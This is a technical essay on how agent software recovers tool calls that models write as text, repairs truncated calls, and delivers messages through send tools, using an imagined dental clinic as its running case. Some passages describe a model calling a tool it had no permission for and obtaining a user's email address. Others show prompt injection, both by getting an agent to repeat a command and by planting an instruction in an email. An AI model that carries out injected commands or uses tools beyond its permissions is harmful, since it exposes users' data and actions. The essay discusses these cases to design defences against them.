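*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a group of agents that set up and run heat-flow simulations. The first version used Qwen 2.5-Coder models, which wrote their tool calls as JSON in the text field. The framework expected calls in the structured call field, so the researchers added a procedure that tries four ways of reading the text, one after another.

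Suppose the clinic's agent used the same procedure, and its model wrote calls such as `{"name": "cancel_appointment", "arguments": {"id": 4417}}`.

| Pass | What the software tries | What it could wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the whole reply as JSON | A reply that contains only a sample command |
| 2 | Read JSON from a Markdown code block | A sample command in a longer explanation |
| 3 | Read the first passage in braces | A command quoted in the middle of a sentence |
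| 4 | Close missing brackets, then fall back on pattern matching | A command that lost its last arguments |

The first pass is fairly safe because people rarely want a reply that consists only of a command. The second is riskier than it looks because models also use code blocks to show examples. By the fourth pass, the software is guessing at text the model never wrote.

Adhikari and colleagues report that 97.8% of 1,369 simulation runs succeeded and that 85.4% of simulation tasks worked at the first attempt. These figures don't measure call recovery, because the researchers didn't compare runs with and without it or count how many calls each pass recovered or misread. An automated parameter sweep produced 805 of the runs. The system has since moved to newer models, one of which (Llama 4 Scout) needs no recovery. A mistaken call also wasted little time, because the average simulation took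 2.49 seconds.

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) searched for JSON in 100 replies from a Qwen2.5-Coder model, all left as text by a mismatched parser. In 97 they found a call that named an available tool and had arguments of the right types. The benchmark counted only 92 of those calls as correct, so five passed every structural check and were still wrong. Wang and Sang warn that this doesn't establish a safe general-purpose fallback. Every request in the test called for a tool, so the test couldn't measure how often the search would mistake a quoted call for one the model meant to make.

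Their result with a smaller model was much worse. A lenient parser found 52 calls in 100 replies, but none named the only available tool, which tested code. The model had "called" the functions it was supposed to write. Software therefore has to check a recovered name against the tools that the model may use. Even structured calls need this check. In an example from *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), a model that was only permitted to list GitHub issues called another tool and obtained the user's email address.

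### Why LiveKit doesn't search text

LiveKit's framework never extracts calls from text, and Wilson gave two reasons, fragility and streaming. The concern about fragility is plausible, since the framework's developers would have to keep up with every model family's format.

An earlier version of Ollama waited for the complete output before deciding whether it contained a tool call, so users saw nothing until then, according to Ollama's *Streaming responses with tool calling* (2025). On a phone call, the caller would hear silence during that wait. If the software streamed the output instead, the agent might already be reading the command aloud when the software recognised it.

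Wilson's further claim that "no framework can recover a tool call the server never structured" is too strong, because PDE-Agents does this. The better argument is that the server is a better place to recover the call. When Wang and Sang replaced both the parser and the chat template for a Qwen2.5-Coder model on vLLM, the server recognised a call in 196 of 200 first replies. Replacing only one recovered no calls. A developer who runs the server can make that repair, but one who uses a provider's server may have to change provider, or use call recovery until the provider fixes its parser.

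### When a quotation becomes a command

A patient who received a leaked command might ask, "You sent me cancel_appointment with the number 4417. What does that mean?" A helpful agent might quote the full command and explain that it cancels a booking. If the clinic's software used PDE-Agents' third pass, it would find the quoted command and cancel the appointment.

The clinic's manager could cause the same problem by asking for a summary of the calendar software's manual. If the manual contains a sample command that cancels appointment 1, and the agent includes it in the summary, software that executes calls found in text may cancel a real appointment. Checking the tool's name and the argument types wouldn't stop it, because the command is well formed and names a real tool. Call recovery also makes prompt injection easier, because an attacker only has to get the agent to repeat a command.

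A user of Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, reported something similar in *Cursor Tool Call Injection Vulnerability*. When the assistant explained how to write tool calls, Cursor displayed the error "Tool [name] not found", and the user inferred that Cursor had tried to execute the example. This is one person's report. The error shows only that Cursor looked for the tool, as it would if it treated the quoted example as a command.

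### Repairs that change the request

Models have an output limit, and a tool call that reaches it may stop before its closing brackets. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a thread in Vapi's support forum, a voice agent with a limit of 250 tokens tried to speak and make a call with nine arguments in the same turn. The software read the incomplete call as having no arguments. The customer's server rejected the call, so it did not carry out a wrong action.

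A repair could have made the outcome worse. In *fix: recover from truncated JSON in tool call arguments*, giulio-leone (2026) proposed that LiveKit's framework close any unfinished text, brackets and braces. giulio-leone reported that truncation affected about 10% of tool calls for some users, particularly with GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service. The proposal concerns calls already in the structured call field, so it doesn't contradict LiveKit's policy on text.

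Another developer, rajveerappan, objected that the repaired call might lack values that were cut off, and suggested asking the model again. giulio-leone replied that a retry might be truncated too, and that the framework would still check the repaired arguments against the tool's definition. That check catches a missing required argument, but not a value that was cut short. If the clinic's model is cut off after `{"id": 44`, closing the brace produces a valid request for appointment 44, which belongs to somebody else. So rajveerappan was right, at least for actions that change something. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

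In *fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output*, sundapeng (2026) explains that repair code in Qwen Code, a programming agent, had turned truncated calls into valid ones and saved half-finished files without a warning. Some providers also reported that the model had finished normally when it had hit its output limit. Qwen Code now checks for itself whether the JSON is complete and rejects truncated calls that edit files. In August, Vercel stopped its AI software library from running tools automatically when a model's output ends for an unsafe reason.

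### Calls that run twice

A model may also mention a call after making it. In Ollama's example, the model requests the weather in Sydney, explains the request and then repeats the same JSON as an illustration. The old parser counted this as two calls. Checking the weather twice is harmless, and cancelling appointment 4417 twice still cancels only one appointment, but charging a patient twice for a missed appointment is an error.

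A tool call that appears in text may not have failed. In Jessica's log from Vapi, the agent spoke the policy lookup, and the software executed it later. A recovery system that ran the call as soon as it appeared would have duplicated it. Before executing a call found in text, software should check whether the same request has already run or is waiting to run.

### Reading tokens and searching text

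Parsers in the serving software also look for calls in the model's output, but they are more trustworthy than call recovery because they can still distinguish a special token from a quoted marker made of ordinary tokens. Call recovery searches the text after the software has turned both into identical characters.

A command's position also helps software tell a real tool call from a quoted one. In Harmony, a real tool call has a recipient in its header. If the clinic's agent quotes a cancellation command in a message on the final output channel, that message has no recipient, so the parser can treat the command as text. A search through the finished message can use only the words. Special tokens aren't a complete safeguard, though, because a model could generate the real marker while trying to quote it.

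Many parsers are less strict than this. EasyDeL, an open-source library that can serve models, documents a parser for MiniMax models that looks for the special tokens' numbers but searches for matching text if the vocabulary lacks them. Its parser for Llama models extracts JSON with a pattern and ignores the surrounding text, much as call recovery on the server does. Ollama's newer parser looks for the prefix that a model puts before its calls, but also accepts JSON without the prefix at the start of the output, because some models omit it there. Limiting this exception to the start of the output would keep a command quoted mid-sentence from running, but not a sample command that opens a reply.

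Token-based parsers also make mistakes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes cases where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b left out a marker or joined it to nearby text. The parser then returned a call with no arguments, or with a corrupted name that combined "shell", a marker and "commentary". The agent's software rejected that name because no such tool existed, and the model got the call right on the next attempt. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fault in open-source parsers that could produce invalid calls when one streamed piece contained more than one token. A call's name and arguments are therefore worth checking even when the call arrives in the proper field.

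### Four ways to handle a suspected call

When the clinic's software finds what looks like a tool call in a reply, it can deliver the text unchanged, remove the call, execute it, or hold the reply and ask the model to issue a proper call. The results of each option depend on the requested action and on whether the model meant to request it.

| Response | The model meant to look up Tuesday's free slots | The model meant to cancel an appointment | The model was quoting a cancellation |
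|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The patient gets the command and no slots | The patient gets the command, and the appointment remains | The patient gets the explanation |
| Strip | The patient gets no slots | The patient may wrongly believe the appointment is cancelled | The explanation has a gap |
| Execute | The patient gets the slots | The clinic cancels the appointment, if the arguments are right | The patient loses the appointment |
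| Hold and ask | The patient gets the slots after a short delay | The clinic cancels the appointment after a short delay | The patient gets the explanation after a short delay, if the model says it was a quotation |

Stripping the call is the worst choice for a cancellation the patient asked for, because it removes the only sign of a problem. Delivering the text is best for a quotation, but the software doesn't detect quotations. Holding the reply works reasonably well in every case if the model answers the question properly.

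A draft change to Roo Code, a programming assistant, would detect tool calls that the model has written as XML-like text, then tell the model which format it used and how to make a proper call (roomote-v0, 2026, *feat: malformed tool call recovery for open-weight models*). The software would never execute the text. One of its detection patterns accepts only tool names that contain an underscore, to avoid mistaking ordinary web markup for a tool call.

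The wording of the request matters. An earlier Roo Code change by roomote (2026) deals with an error message so brief that models repeated the same mistake until the task stalled. In a similar loop in Qwen Code, the model kept sending the same oversized call because nothing told it that the call was too long. The clinic's message also has to allow for quotations, because a model told only to issue a proper call might turn its harmless example into a real cancellation. A better message would ask the model either to make the call or to confirm that the text is for the patient.

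There is some evidence that retries help. In one configuration of PDE-Agents, 12 of 50 tasks failed before Adhikari and colleagues added an automatic retry, and 3 failed afterwards. But the retry repeated the whole task, so the result doesn't show how often a model corrects a single call.

### A rule based on cost

Let q be the probability that a recovered call is exactly what the model meant to request. Let W be the cost of executing a wrong call, and H the average cost of holding the reply and asking again, including retries that fail. Executing the call is cheaper on average when

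(1 − q) × W < H

In Wang and Sang's test, 92 of the 97 recovered calls were correct, so q was about 0.95. At that accuracy, executing a recovered call makes sense only if a wrong action is less than about 19 times as bad as asking again. The value of q is probably lower in chats where people quote commands.

A mistaken search for free slots wastes one database query, which probably takes fewer resources than another request to the model, so the software can execute the search. A mistaken cancellation makes a patient lose an appointment and takes up staff time. If that is 500 times as bad as a short delay, q would have to exceed 99.8% to justify executing the cancellation. No published evidence supports such a figure, so the software should hold the reply and ask.

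Qwen Code draws a similar line by rejecting truncated edits while letting truncated reads run. But a lookup isn't always harmless. The tool that returned the GitHub user's email address only read data, and a lookup with the wrong patient's number could put private records into the conversation. The clinic should therefore execute a call from text only if all of these are true:

- The tool changes nothing and returns only information that this patient may see.
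- The model had permission to use the tool, and its arguments are complete and valid.
- The call is the entire reply, as in PDE-Agents' first pass.
- The same request hasn't already run and isn't waiting to run.

For any other suspected call, the software should ask the model again, but limit the number of attempts so that the patient isn't left waiting while the model repeats its mistake.

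## Should an agent speak only through a send tool?

In many of the leaks described so far, a person received a command because software treated any text left in the model's reply as a message. An agent can instead keep text private unless the model calls a tool to send it.

Under automatic delivery, the model's final text goes to the person. Under send-tool delivery, the person receives only what the model puts in a call to a send tool, a tool whose only effect is to send a message. The clinic's agent would then confirm a booking with this call:

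`send_message{"text": "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00."}`

The patient gets the sentence in quotation marks. If the model also writes "Patient has cancelled twice" or a stray `move_appointment` command outside the call, that text stays in the clinic's logs. The send tool keeps the stray command from reaching the patient, but nothing executes it, so the appointment still doesn't move.

A send tool also adds a way to fail, because the confirmation is now itself a tool call. The patient gets nothing if the model omits the call or the server doesn't recognise it.

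### How MemGPT sent its messages

MemGPT, the 2023 agent design that sent its messages through send_message, made every action a tool call. According to Letta, the company behind it, MemGPT also added two arguments to its tools. The model wrote its reasoning in `thinking` and used `request_heartbeat` to ask for another turn. (These heartbeats are unrelated to OpenClaw's timed checks.)

At the clinic, such an agent would call move_appointment with request_heartbeat set to true, because it needs to see the result. It would then call send_message with request_heartbeat set to false, and stop. The default was false, so an agent that omitted the argument stopped early. If it omitted the argument when calling move_appointment, the appointment would move but the patient wouldn't be told.

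The design gave reasoning, commands and messages separate places, at a time when models had no built-in way to reason before answering. It also let developers apply tool rules, which force tool calls to follow a set pattern. For example, the clinic could have required a calendar lookup before any call to send_message, so that the agent couldn't confirm a booking it hadn't checked.

### Why Letta dropped send_message

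In October 2025 Letta introduced a design without send_message, in which the model answers in ordinary text. Letta said that this "significantly improves performance" for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It explained that AI companies now train their models on a particular pattern of reasoning, tool calls and replies, and that an agent works better when it follows the pattern its model has learned.

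That is plausible, but Letta gives no scores. The redesign also changed how the model reasons, what its system prompt contains and how it decides to stop, so even a measured improvement wouldn't show that send_message had been the problem. Letta's claim concerns general performance and doesn't mention leaks.

Letta also listed what developers would lose. Tool rules can no longer apply to messages, because a message is no longer a tool call. Models without built-in reasoning no longer write out their reasoning, and heartbeats are gone. In return, developers can use models that don't support tool calls, which they couldn't do with MemGPT.

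Letta's *Architecture migration guide* advises developers not to switch if their agents work well on older models or if critical integrations depend on send_message. It says those who do switch must clear any old send_message calls from the agent's message history, because the import may otherwise fail. The agent then doesn't remember recent messages. A model with dozens of old send_message calls in its history may also imitate them and write another. The new design has no send_message tool, so the patient might receive that call as text.

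Letta later gave Letta Code, its agent for programmers, what looks like a send tool for chat apps. The tool, MessageChannel, can send messages, reactions and files to WhatsApp. Letta's *Changelog* also lists "reply contract reminders" for MessageChannel and, in a later entry, reply reminders for Telegram. The one-line entries don't explain the contract, but it probably means that the agent has to reply through MessageChannel, and the reminders were probably added because models sometimes failed to.

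This doesn't necessarily mean Letta changed its mind. The person at the computer already reads a programming agent's ordinary text, so the agent needs another way to mark a message for somebody on WhatsApp.

### How Claude Code replies to a phone

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the same problem. People could control it from Telegram and Discord by March 2026, when devstarsj's *Claude Code Channels* (2026) appeared. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* still labels the feature a research preview. Anthropic calls each connection a channel, a term unrelated to Harmony's output channels.

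Suppose the clinic's developer leaves Claude Code working on the booking software and asks from a phone whether the tests passed.

1. A plugin on the developer's computer receives the Telegram message and checks that the sender is on a list of approved people.
2. The plugin passes the message to the open Claude Code session. Claude receives it inside a tag that gives its source and a chat_id, which identifies the Telegram conversation.
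3. Claude runs the tests.
4. Claude calls the plugin's reply tool with two arguments, the chat_id from the tag and the text "Two tests failed."
5. The plugin posts the text to Telegram and returns the word "sent" to Claude.

The terminal shows the developer's question, the tool call and the confirmation, but not the text of the reply, which appears only on Telegram.

The model needs instructions to use the send tool. Anthropic's *Channels reference* suggests this wording for people who build their own plugin: "Reply with the reply tool, passing the chat_id from the tag." The sample names the right tool but omits that the model's ordinary text stays in the terminal. A developer could add a sentence such as "The sender can't see anything you write outside the reply tool." This short addition directly addresses the most likely mistake, though Anthropic gives no test of either wording.

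The confirmation also doesn't show that a message arrived. In Anthropic's sample code, the plugin passes the text to a sending function and returns "sent" without checking the outcome, which is fine for the local demonstration. But if a developer replaced that function with a request to Telegram and kept the rest, the plugin would still return "sent" when Telegram rejected a message, wrongly indicating to both Claude and the person at the terminal that it had arrived.

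### When the reply itself needs approval

Claude Code asks for permission before it uses some tools, which can include the reply tool. In a test from a newer edition of Anthropic's *Channels reference*, Claude lists the files in a folder without asking, because listing them changes nothing. When it then calls the reply tool to send the list, a permission dialog opens, and the person on Telegram doesn't get the answer until somebody approves the call.

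A plugin can forward the dialog to the phone. The developer then receives a message with the tool's name and a description of the call, and replies "yes" or "no" followed by a five-letter code. The plugin sends these details on purpose, because the developer has to judge the call. The details may include a password, so recent versions of Claude Code mask credentials they can recognise.

The approval is in-band signalling because it travels in the same chat as ordinary messages. The plugin treats a message as a decision only if the whole text fits the expected format, and Claude Code accepts only a code that belongs to an open request. Each code has five letters, drawn from the alphabet without l, which can look like a 1. That gives 9,765,625 possible codes, so an ordinary message is very unlikely to match an open request's code by accident. "Approve it" doesn't fit the format, so it goes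 to Claude as a normal message and the dialog stays open.

### OpenClaw's message_tool mode

OpenClaw supports both designs and has changed its default for group chats. realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a third-party summary of OpenClaw's April release, lists a new setting that makes the agent use a send tool in every kind of chat. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Groups* listed this mode, called message_tool, as the default for group chats. The agent could read the conversation and stay silent by not calling the tool, so it rarely needed NO_REPLY.

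Automatic delivery is the default again in the current edition of OpenClaw's *Groups*. Neither edition explains the change, but both warn that message_tool depends on a model that reliably calls tools, so lost replies are the most likely reason.

In message_tool mode, the model speaks by calling a tool named message with the action "send". It can also state whether a message is the final answer. At the clinic, the agent might send these two:

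| Text | Value of `final` | How OpenClaw treats the patient's request |
|---|---|---|
| "Checking the calendar now." | false | Still unanswered |
| "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00." | true | Answered |

The final field serves the same purpose as the phase field in OpenAI's API, but it is part of the message the software sends, so no later program has to match a label to a piece of text. According to OpenClaw, a failed send doesn't count as an answer, and neither does a message to a different conversation. If the patient asks a second question while the agent is working, the final reply to the first doesn't mark the second as answered.

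The model can still get the label wrong. OpenClaw normally treats a sent message as final if the model leaves the field out, so an unlabelled "Checking the calendar now." would count as the answer. Emoji reactions have the opposite default, and a thumbs-up ends the turn only if the model marks it as final. This makes sense because a reaction more often means "I've seen this" than "I've finished", but the model has to follow two different rules.

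According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, replies to authorised commands and notices that a task has finished bypass the tool, because OpenClaw's own software produces them. If the owner's settings block the message tool, OpenClaw returns to automatic delivery rather than send nothing, and its diagnostic command warns about the mismatch. The warning matters to an owner who chose the mode for privacy, because the model's final text becomes visible again.

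### When the model forgets to send

When an agent can speak only through a send tool, it typically fails by writing a good answer and never sending it. Martin_Sarsale1's *Agent-AI and Whatsapp tool (to send menssages)* describes an n8n agent that was meant to ask people for missing information over WhatsApp. The agent never used its tool for sending WhatsApp messages and instead wrote each question as ordinary output, which the person couldn't see.

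One reply in the thread said that n8n's agents don't carry out external actions, even with a tool attached. Another user had seen Gemini models ignore tools despite explicit instructions. Nobody posted a log, so the cause is unclear. The accepted advice was to deliver the agent's output automatically by adding a step after the agent that sends it to WhatsApp. Martin_Sarsale1 had already tried this and said it worked.

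If a reply is expected but the model writes it as text without calling the send tool, OpenClaw keeps the text private and prompts the model once more. The model can then send the reply through the tool, or answer NO_REPLY if none is needed. If the second attempt fails, the person gets a notice: "No answer was returned. Ask again if you still need one."

The first version of this retry missed some answers. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration*, it applied only to "substantive" replies and ignored short notes. But a short reply can be a complete answer, like "No" to the patient who asked whether Tuesday was free. OpenClaw's August release notes also list a fix for lost replies in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Text in these languages often needs fewer characters, so a length test may have misclassified full answers as short notes. OpenClaw now retries regardless of length.

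The wording of the notice has also changed. It used to say "I generated a reply but could not deliver it to this chat." The new text is easier to understand but less accurate, since the model may well have written an answer. It could also mislead people about what the agent has done. Suppose the clinic's agent moves the appointment but fails to send the confirmation. If the patient follows the notice and asks again for "a later slot", the agent might move the appointment a second time.

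A forgotten send call therefore tends to do the reverse of a command leak, because the appointment may have moved without the patient knowing.

### How much a retry can fix

The share of replies lost is the chance that the model forgets the send call multiplied by the chance that the retry also fails. If the clinic's model forgot 2% of its calls and a retry recovered three quarters of them, the clinic would lose 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of its replies. Both rates are assumptions, because OpenClaw doesn't publish its own.

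The retry can't help if the server has no working parser for the model's calls. The second send call would land in the text field too, so r would be 1. With automatic delivery, patients would see raw commands but still get ordinary answers, while with send-tool delivery they would get no answers. The clinic would probably notice complete silence within hours, but it might never hear about an occasional lost reply.

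Models that switch between formats would fall somewhere in between. If the compressed Nemotron model that Zhu and colleagues tested could speak only through a send tool and made the same mistakes, about a quarter of its messages would not be delivered on the first attempt.

Forcing a tool call, where the model allows it, would prevent the agent from omitting the call, but it wouldn't fix the parser or rule out duplicate messages. A send can time out after the messaging service has accepted the text, and a model that receives an error may send the same message again. Since August, OpenClaw has recorded such a send as uncertain instead of repeating it, and can warn the user at the next contact.

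### Messages to the wrong person

Automatic delivery normally sends a reply back to the conversation that prompted it. With a reply tool like Claude Code's, the model has to copy the chat_id into each call, and if it uses a wrong but valid chat_id, the text goes to somebody else.

The risk is small when the session contains one conversation, but it grows when several people write at once, because Anthropic delivers messages that arrive while Claude is busy as a group on the next turn. Claude then has to match each answer to the right chat_id. If the clinic used this design with its patients, one mistake could reveal somebody's dental treatment to a stranger. The approved list wouldn't prevent this, since it controls who can write to Claude, and the sample reply tool doesn't check where answers go.

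The risk is inferred from the design, since Anthropic's manual describes no incident of this kind. Software can reduce it by setting the recipient itself. OpenClaw does this in one situation: if the model names no recipient for a private reply, OpenClaw sends it to the person who wrote.

### What a send tool does and doesn't prevent

The same mistake has different results in the two designs. This comparison assumes no retries and, for send-tool delivery, that the model chooses the recipient.

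| Mistake | Automatic delivery | Send-tool delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The server can't parse any tool calls | The patient gets raw commands | The patient gets nothing |
| The model writes one command as text | The patient gets the command | The command stays private, and its action still doesn't happen |
| Software mistakes reasoning for the answer | The patient gets the reasoning | The reasoning stays private |
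| The model writes its answer as ordinary text | The patient gets the answer, as intended | The patient gets nothing |
| The model copies the wrong chat_id | The mistake can't occur | Another person gets the answer |
| The model includes private notes in its message | The patient gets the notes | The patient gets the notes |

The last row shows that a send tool checks where the model put the text, not what the text contains. If the model writes "Patient has cancelled twice. Your new slot is Tuesday." as the argument, the software sends both sentences.

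The second row has a catch too, since the model may go on to send a cheerful confirmation through the proper tool.

The private text isn't completely safe either. OpenClaw's August notes include a fix to keep replies from timed checks private in message_tool mode, which suggests that some had become visible. The one-line entry gives no count of affected users, but it shows that the design still relies on every delivery route to keep private text private.

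### When each design makes sense

The documentation from Letta, Anthropic and OpenClaw gives no leak or loss rates for either design and does not compare the two on the same model and tasks. The choice therefore depends on whether leaks or losses would do more harm, and on how well the model calls tools.

Automatic delivery suits a conversation with one person who is waiting for an answer. It is also safer for models that often fail to call tools, and OpenClaw recommends it for them. Voice agents benefit too, because speech can start as soon as the first words of ordinary text arrive. Software usually runs a send tool only after the model has finished writing the tool call, so the caller would wait in silence until then.

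A send tool makes more sense when most of the agent's text isn't meant for the person on the phone. Claude Code, for example, may write pages of notes about a program before it has one sentence worth sending to Telegram. Group chats are similar, because an agent that follows every conversation should usually say nothing. OpenClaw recommends message_tool for these shared rooms when the model calls tools as reliably as GPT-6 Astra. For chatter not addressed to the agent, it requires the tool even if the rest of the group uses automatic delivery. Losing a remark there does little harm compared with interrupting everybody with an unwanted one.

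The clinic's SMS line is closer to the private conversation. Each patient has asked for something, the answer goes back to the same number, and a patient who gets no reply could miss an appointment. Automatic delivery is probably the better choice, as long as the server reliably puts tool calls in their own field.

But if the same agent also has to alert a dentist about a patient's swelling, it needs a send tool for that message, because automatic delivery would send it to the patient. The clinic can combine the two, with automatic replies to the patient and a send tool for everyone else. The agent's last text would still go to the patient, though, so a note such as "Told the dentist this one sounds anxious" would leak even if every tool call worked.

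## How should a delivery pipeline keep commands and messages apart?

The dental clinic now sends automatic replies to patients and uses a send tool for everyone else. Its software must still classify each piece of output, determine who may receive it and handle replies that look wrong. Most of the rules come from OpenClaw, OpenAI, Anthropic and two published protocols. The rest are inferences from the leaks, especially the last check before sending and the line that confirms each booking. The documentation describes only how these systems should behave, so the argument for the design is based on how the failures happen.

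### Sort the output once

The parser in the serving software should sort the model's raw output once and give each piece a type. The clinic needs five.

| Type | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00." | The patient |
| Tool call | move_appointment, with its arguments | The calendar software |
| Reasoning | "Patient has cancelled twice." | The clinic's log |
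| Progress note | "Checking the calendar now." | The log, or the patient if the clinic wants that |
| Silence | A recorded decision to send nothing | The log |

Every later program then reads the type instead of searching the text for clues. OpenClaw already does this for visible and silent replies. Extending the rule to all five types is an inference, but OpenAI's hosted models come close. *Create a model response*, part of OpenAI's API reference, defines messages and tool calls as separate items, and a message can have the status "incomplete". The clinic should never send an incomplete message, because one cut off at "You're booked for Tuesday at 1" could bring a patient in at the wrong hour.

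Deliberate silence needs its own type, because an empty reply could also be a failure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, has a rule for a similar problem. MCP's *Resources* (2026) forbids servers from answering a request for a missing file with an empty list, since that could also mean the file exists but is empty.

### Permit known types instead of blocking known strings

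OpenClaw's early fixes for NO_REPLY blocked strings. Each one added another pattern that the software should keep out of the chat. The clinic can instead list the types that may go out. If B is the set of blocked strings and P the set of permitted types, the two rules for a piece of output x are:

- Blocking: deliver x unless it matches something in B.
- Permitting: deliver x only if type(x) is in P.

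The two rules differ in how they handle items nobody planned for. If an update to the model's API adds a new kind of item, the software sends it to the patient under the blocking rule and holds it under the permitting rule. vLLM's old filter leaked search inputs because it was a blocking rule that showed everything except analysis.

Blocking also takes more upkeep. OpenAI's API accepts more than thirty kinds of item as input to a conversation. A blocking rule has to cover nearly all of them, while the clinic's permitted list can contain just ordinary message text and refusals.

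A list of permitted types can omit one that should be delivered. OpenAI's API, for example, gives a refusal a different type from ordinary text, so if a developer left refusals off the list, patients would get no answer whenever the model declined a request. But the software has a record of what it held back, so it can try again or alert the staff. This is the main reason to prefer a permitted list over a blocking rule, which leaves no record when it fails.

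If a response contains a good message and an unknown item, the clinic should send the message and hold only the unknown item. Otherwise a harmless new item, such as a list of citations, could stop every reply.

### What AG-UI and MCP already provide

AG-UI is an open protocol for the stream of events between an agent and the app a person uses. According to its overview, the current working draft has 31 event types in eight families. Text messages, tool calls, reasoning and "activity" (progress that an app shows outside the conversation) each have their own family.

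An app can therefore display the text messages and ignore the reasoning. AG-UI's *Reasoning* explicitly allows this and warns that reasoning "routinely contains material the producer chose not to say in the answer."

Under the draft rules for version 1.0 in AG-UI's *Processing Model*, an app's software must drop an event whose type it doesn't recognise, and should log a warning. An invalid value in a known field, such as a number where a message's identifier should be text, must end the run. The reasoning is that an unknown type probably comes from a newer version of the protocol, whereas an invalid value is a bug that somebody should fix.

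Unlike AG-UI, the clinic's software also has to check whether the patient still needs a reply after it drops an event, because that event may have been the only answer. Adopting the protocol does not guarantee the protection either. According to the draft, the Python and .NET libraries had no stage that removed unknown material before the app received it.

MCP lets a tool or file server label content as meant for the "user", the "assistant" or both. The clinic's calendar might return a patient's cancellation history for the assistant and "Tuesday 14:00 is free" for the user. OpenClaw similarly splits tool results into one field for the model and another for the screen and the logs, and removes the second field before sending the result to the model.

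These labels describe what a tool returns and don't carry over to what the model writes next. If the model repeats the cancellation history in its reply, the reply won't have the original's label. MCP also treats the audience as a hint to the receiving software. In a March post about a related set of tool labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers advised developers to rely for guarantees on controls that don't depend on hints. The clinic should therefore enforce its permitted list in its own code.

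Neither standard detects a command that the server has already classified as text. In AG-UI, for example, `move_appointment{"id": 4417}` would arrive as a valid text message.

### Let code choose the recipient

The clinic's software should store the number the patient wrote from before the model runs, then send the model's reply to that number. Because the model never writes the number, it can't copy the wrong one, as it could with the chat_id in Claude Code's reply tool.

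OpenClaw takes this approach to emoji reactions in its web chat. The model supplies only the emoji, and OpenClaw attaches it to the message the agent is answering. It can't attach a reaction to a queued message until the agent starts working on that message. The model's permission to react this way ends with the turn.

The send tool for staff needs to be more flexible, because the agent has to choose which staff member to message. A sensible design, though none of these products documents it, would let the model pick a role from a short list, such as "dentist on duty" or "reception", and have code look up the number. The model could still pick the wrong role, but it couldn't send one patient's details to another. An attacker who planted "text these records to this number" in an email would also fail, because no tool would accept a phone number.

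### A last check before sending

Just before the software sends the text, it should check the words for signs of a command. This check is needed because the server can give a stray command the type "message", and no other step looks at the words.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* supports a check of this kind. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its output before other systems act on it. The guidance mostly covers attacks, such as a model's text running as code in a browser. One remedy is to encode the output so that a browser shows it as plain characters, but the clinic's patient would still read the command. OWASP ranked the risk fifth in 2025 and, according to SC Media, last of ten in 2026.

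For text messages to patients, the clinic can permit only certain characters rather than add another rule that blocks known call formats, which would miss the next model's format. The check would allow letters, digits, spaces, emoji and everyday punctuation, and hold any message that contains an underscore, a brace, a square or angle bracket, or a backtick. It would also hold any message that contains the name of one of the agent's tools, so the tools should have names that nobody would use in conversation.

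This rule is an untested inference, but it is easy to check against the known leaks. It would have held back "functions.transfer_call", "tools_output" and "NO_REPLY." with its full stop. It would also have held back the compressed Nemotron model's stray calls in both formats, including the four without a tool name. It would miss unlabelled reasoning such as "Patient has cancelled twice", which reads as an ordinary sentence. It wouldn't work for a programming assistant, whose users expect to see brackets and underscores.

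When the check finds what looks like a command in a message, it should hold the whole message and never edit it. Removing the command would hide the fact that the intended action never happened, and executing it could run a command that the message was only quoting.

### After a hold

The software should first tell the model what went wrong. MCP distinguishes two kinds of error that matter here. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that the model reads a tool error and can recover from it, but never sees a protocol error. Under a change that is now final, invalid arguments count as tool errors, so that the model can correct them without a person's help (Model Context Protocol calls this self-correction). A held message should work the same way. The clinic might return this to the model:

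"The patient has not received your reply, because it looks like a tool call. If you meant to use a tool, call it. If you were explaining something, use plain words."

An explicit error should also make a false confirmation less likely. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, Gemini was honest about every failure that the tool signalled, though those tests didn't involve held messages.

Even with this wording, a model might turn a quoted example into a real call, so the clinic should ask the patient to confirm any cancellation first, whether or not there has been a hold.

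Two retries are a reasonable limit for the clinic, since a server without a working parser will fail every time.

A retry must not repeat what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent charges a patient for a missed appointment and then writes a garbled message about it. If the software restarts the whole request, it could charge the patient twice. The clinic's software should record every action that changes something and return the earlier result if the model requests the same action again. If the calendar times out without confirming a change, the software should check the booking before trying again.

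MCP also lets a tool carry a label declaring that calling it again with the same arguments is safe. A tool with no label counts as unsafe to repeat. A false label could lead to an unsafe repeat, so the clinic should trust only the labels on its own tools.

A messaging service may also create duplicates by delivering the same incoming message again after a lost connection, and the agent would then act on it twice. OpenClaw keeps each message's identifier for 20 minutes, or until it has stored 5,000 of them, and ignores repeats.

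### When a reply is owed

OpenClaw has the most detailed published rule for what to do when no answer appears. The rule depends on whether the agent owes an answer. The agent normally owes one to somebody who writes to it directly and to a group request it has accepted, but not to a group remark that isn't addressed to it.

If the model returns nothing and no reply is due, OpenClaw ends the turn quietly. If a reply is due, the procedure is longer:

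1. OpenClaw makes a limited attempt to get an answer, without repeating completed actions.
2. If the owner has set up other models as substitutes, it tries those too.
3. If none of them answers, it records the run as failed and sends its notice that no answer was returned.

The person gets at most one notice per request, however many models failed. Progress notes don't count as the answer. If an earlier reply is still on its way to the messaging service, OpenClaw waits to see whether the delivery succeeds before it sends a replacement. Otherwise, when delivery is slow, the person could get both the answer and a message apologizing for not having one.

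OpenClaw doesn't save the notice as the assistant's answer, and it prevents failure notices in the chat history from later becoming instructions to the model. This is sensible because models tend to imitate what they find in a conversation.

The clinic should depart from OpenClaw in one respect, by treating silence after a patient's message as a missing answer. OpenClaw lets a reply of exactly NO_REPLY end a chat silently even when the person would normally get an answer. This suits an owner who knows how the assistant works, but a patient can't tell deliberate silence from a broken system.

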